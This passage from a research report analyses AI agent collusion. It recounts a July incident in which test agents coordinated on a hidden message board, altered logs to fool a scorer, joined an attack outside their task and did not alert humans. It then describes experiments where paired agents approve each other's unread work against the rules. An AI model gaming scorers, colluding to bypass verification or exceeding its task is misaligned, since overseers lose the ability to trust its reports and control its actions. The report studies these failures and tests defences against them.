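The agents could also check claims more easily than cartel members can, because any of them could test a technique by trying it. Several agents reproduced important results, and the coordinator asked two others to audit its own findings. These checks did not catch every error. One agent wrongly predicted that many of the agents' machines would soon restart, and others rushed an experiment as a result.

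Agents sometimes noticed that others were ignoring a HOLD, but they had more trouble telling who had posted a message, because anyone could use any name. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began to add cryptographic signatures, which let readers confirm that messages came from the same sender. Wijk and colleagues found 429 signed messages from 19 agents that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

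Agents rarely compensated each other. In one exchange, an agent offered to run a program for another if the other did the same in return. Agents that gave up their own tasks for the group generally received nothing.

The report describes no case of the group punishing an agent for breaking a rule, although agents complained, vetoed plans and pressured reluctant volunteers. The investigators also noticed no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the others' work without contributing.

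#### Secrecy and informers

The group made little effort to hide from people, and agents only rarely reasoned about avoiding being detected by them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% altered small parts of it in tests, but their aim was to fool the scorer.

The agents did not need better secrecy at the time because nobody stopped them. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in May. In late June, staff investigating an alert traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board, but advised that the test could continue. The leaders handling incidents did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so a similar group might not last as long among agents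 that customers use.

No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. Most of these decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. At least one agent refused to join the attack on the grounds that the attack was malicious, but others went ahead even though they knew it was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

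One possible explanation, from Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is that the agents that joined the board were unusually unwilling to report it, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The lack of an obvious person to tell may also have mattered. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the coding agents that reported a teammate's cheating had a final report to put it in.

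#### What the transcripts can establish

The evidence on what the group did not do is weaker than the evidence on its size. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

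None of the 12 searches they ran on all the transcripts looked specifically for punishment or free-riding. One covered team structures, but they had no time to read much of the resulting analysis. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their report, although they say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

### Why the group needed so little enforcement

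The group's lack of punishment makes sense if its members largely wanted the same thing. In the worked example at the start of this report, a firm that undercuts its partner gains 8 in the first period at the partner's expense. By contrast, an agent that kept a discovery from the board would usually have gained nothing except the effort saved by not writing a message. It had little reason to cheat, so the group did not need to deter it.

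Shared goals only partly explain why agents gave up their own tasks. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success, and an experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the others would gain five successes and the volunteer would lose 0.05. An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse, but one that valued another agent's success more than 1% as much as its own would volunteer. The recruiters made the sacrifice even smaller by approaching agents whose tasks already seemed lost.

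This willingness to help may have come from the agents' training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes this led them to use improvised channels as well. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), another reconstruction of the incident, found that agents asked others for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate.

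If the training matters more than the shared goal, such agents might also cooperate when their interests conflict. Anthropic's experiment, in which agents with conflicting tasks sabotaged each other, is some evidence against this, but those agents ran on another company's models.

#### Conflicts within the group

The disputes on the board partly test the idea that shared interests held the group together. Some disputes arose by accident. For example, an agent discovered that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and decided to restore them and post a VETO. Clearer rules might have prevented such disputes, because the agents did not necessarily want different outcomes.

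Other disputes arose when helping the group went against an agent's own interests. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably end its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could help hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

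The agent that had invented a way to collect information about the scorer also abandoned its attempt, after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. A third agent considered not telling the others about a method of access until it had finished using it, partly because heavy use might lead someone to close it off.

Cooperation was therefore less reliable when agents had to give something up for it, which is consistent with the group depending on shared interests. Persuasion alone kept the group together through these disputes, but few members had much to gain by leaving. The incident suggests that agents can already organise themselves, but it does not show whether they could maintain a cartel whose members profit from cheating.

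An owner might try to prevent such groups by making agents compete. Anderson warns that agents rewarded for outperforming each other could free-ride or take credit for others' work. Competition can also encourage cartels. Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulation where it ran a vending business against other agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

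### Agents that approve each other's unchecked work

Two agents can cooperate against an owner's rules without a coordinator or any plan to cheat. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) introduced a game in which each of two agents completes a task, then decides whether to accept the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. The log is too long to fit in the messages agents can send, so they should always reject. Across ten models, pairs came to accept each other's work in 93.6% of runs.

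This is because an agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct, whether or not it read the log. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it unread earns 10(1 − *p*). In the *PROVE* experiments (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), *p* was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3.

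In this game, an agent also earns points when its partner judges its work correctly, so both agents lose an average of 7.4 points if one goes back to following the rule. Neither has a reason to leave the arrangement, so they don't need to punish each other to maintain it.

The agents usually persuade themselves to break the rule. They write private notes after each round, and in 98 of 100 cases, agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next round 64% of the time after such a note, and 11% of the time after other notes.

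An owner could try to add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ. Accepting unread work then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting it earns 1 − 2*p*. Accepting still pays more as long as

λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed 11 when partners are right 87% of the time, 36 when they are right 95%, and 196 when they are right 99%. Agents therefore have more reason to stop checking each other as they become more accurate.

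#### How long the habit lasts

In *Sticky Collusion*, Joshua Cahyono tests what ends this behaviour once it has formed. He had pairs of agents check Python functions for bugs. When both agents in a pair had accepted each other's work for the second time, he saved the pair's history and continued it several times, changing one condition each time, so that he could compare each pair with itself. He did this with 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work afterwards.

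| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped and the agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| One agent was replaced and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
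| One agent was replaced and the reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents' memories were erased and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but it was not needed to sustain it. With the 10-point penalty, accepting unread work never earned more points than rejecting it, even if the partner was always right, yet most pairs kept colluding.

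When the reward was absent, replacing one agent ended joint collusion only because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward was present, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Gemini pairs with one experienced colluder were colluding within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for pairs of new agents. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from another developer.

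The agents' memories kept the collusion going, and erasing only part of them often didn't stop it. Deleting past conversations ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% with Gemini, but left it at 100% with DeepSeek. In a test of only five pairs, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember just their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

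These results may overstate how persistent collusion is, because *Sticky Collusion* follows only pairs that had started to collude within ten episodes. The main tests also cover only one type of task, checking code. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion, though only five pairs took part. The habit of colluding did not make agents careless in general. When a partner warned that its work might be wrong, GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases.

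Cahyono's two market tests could not show whether a price cartel would be as hard to break up, because new agents in those tests did not start from competitive prices.

#### Removing the cause

The agents stopped colluding as soon as they could follow the rule. Cahyono told pairs that they could now send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had been willing to check each other's work all along but had no permitted way to approve it.

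The July incident also began with tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, but impossible tasks remained in the test it resumed the next day, and agents built a new board on July 8. Removing those tasks would probably have given fewer agents a reason to look for the board. But owners can't always tell in advance that a task is impossible, and agents may also coordinate to make a possible task easier.

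Training may help where an owner cannot remove the cause. Luo and colleagues trained agents running on Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on evidence. If an agent didn't have the log, it lost a point for accepting work and nothing for rejecting it. If it had the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the agents completed their own tasks about as well as before. During the tests they still heard that their rejections had been wrong, but this rarely changed their next verdict. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, it still withheld approval, but its partner kept accepting unverified work.
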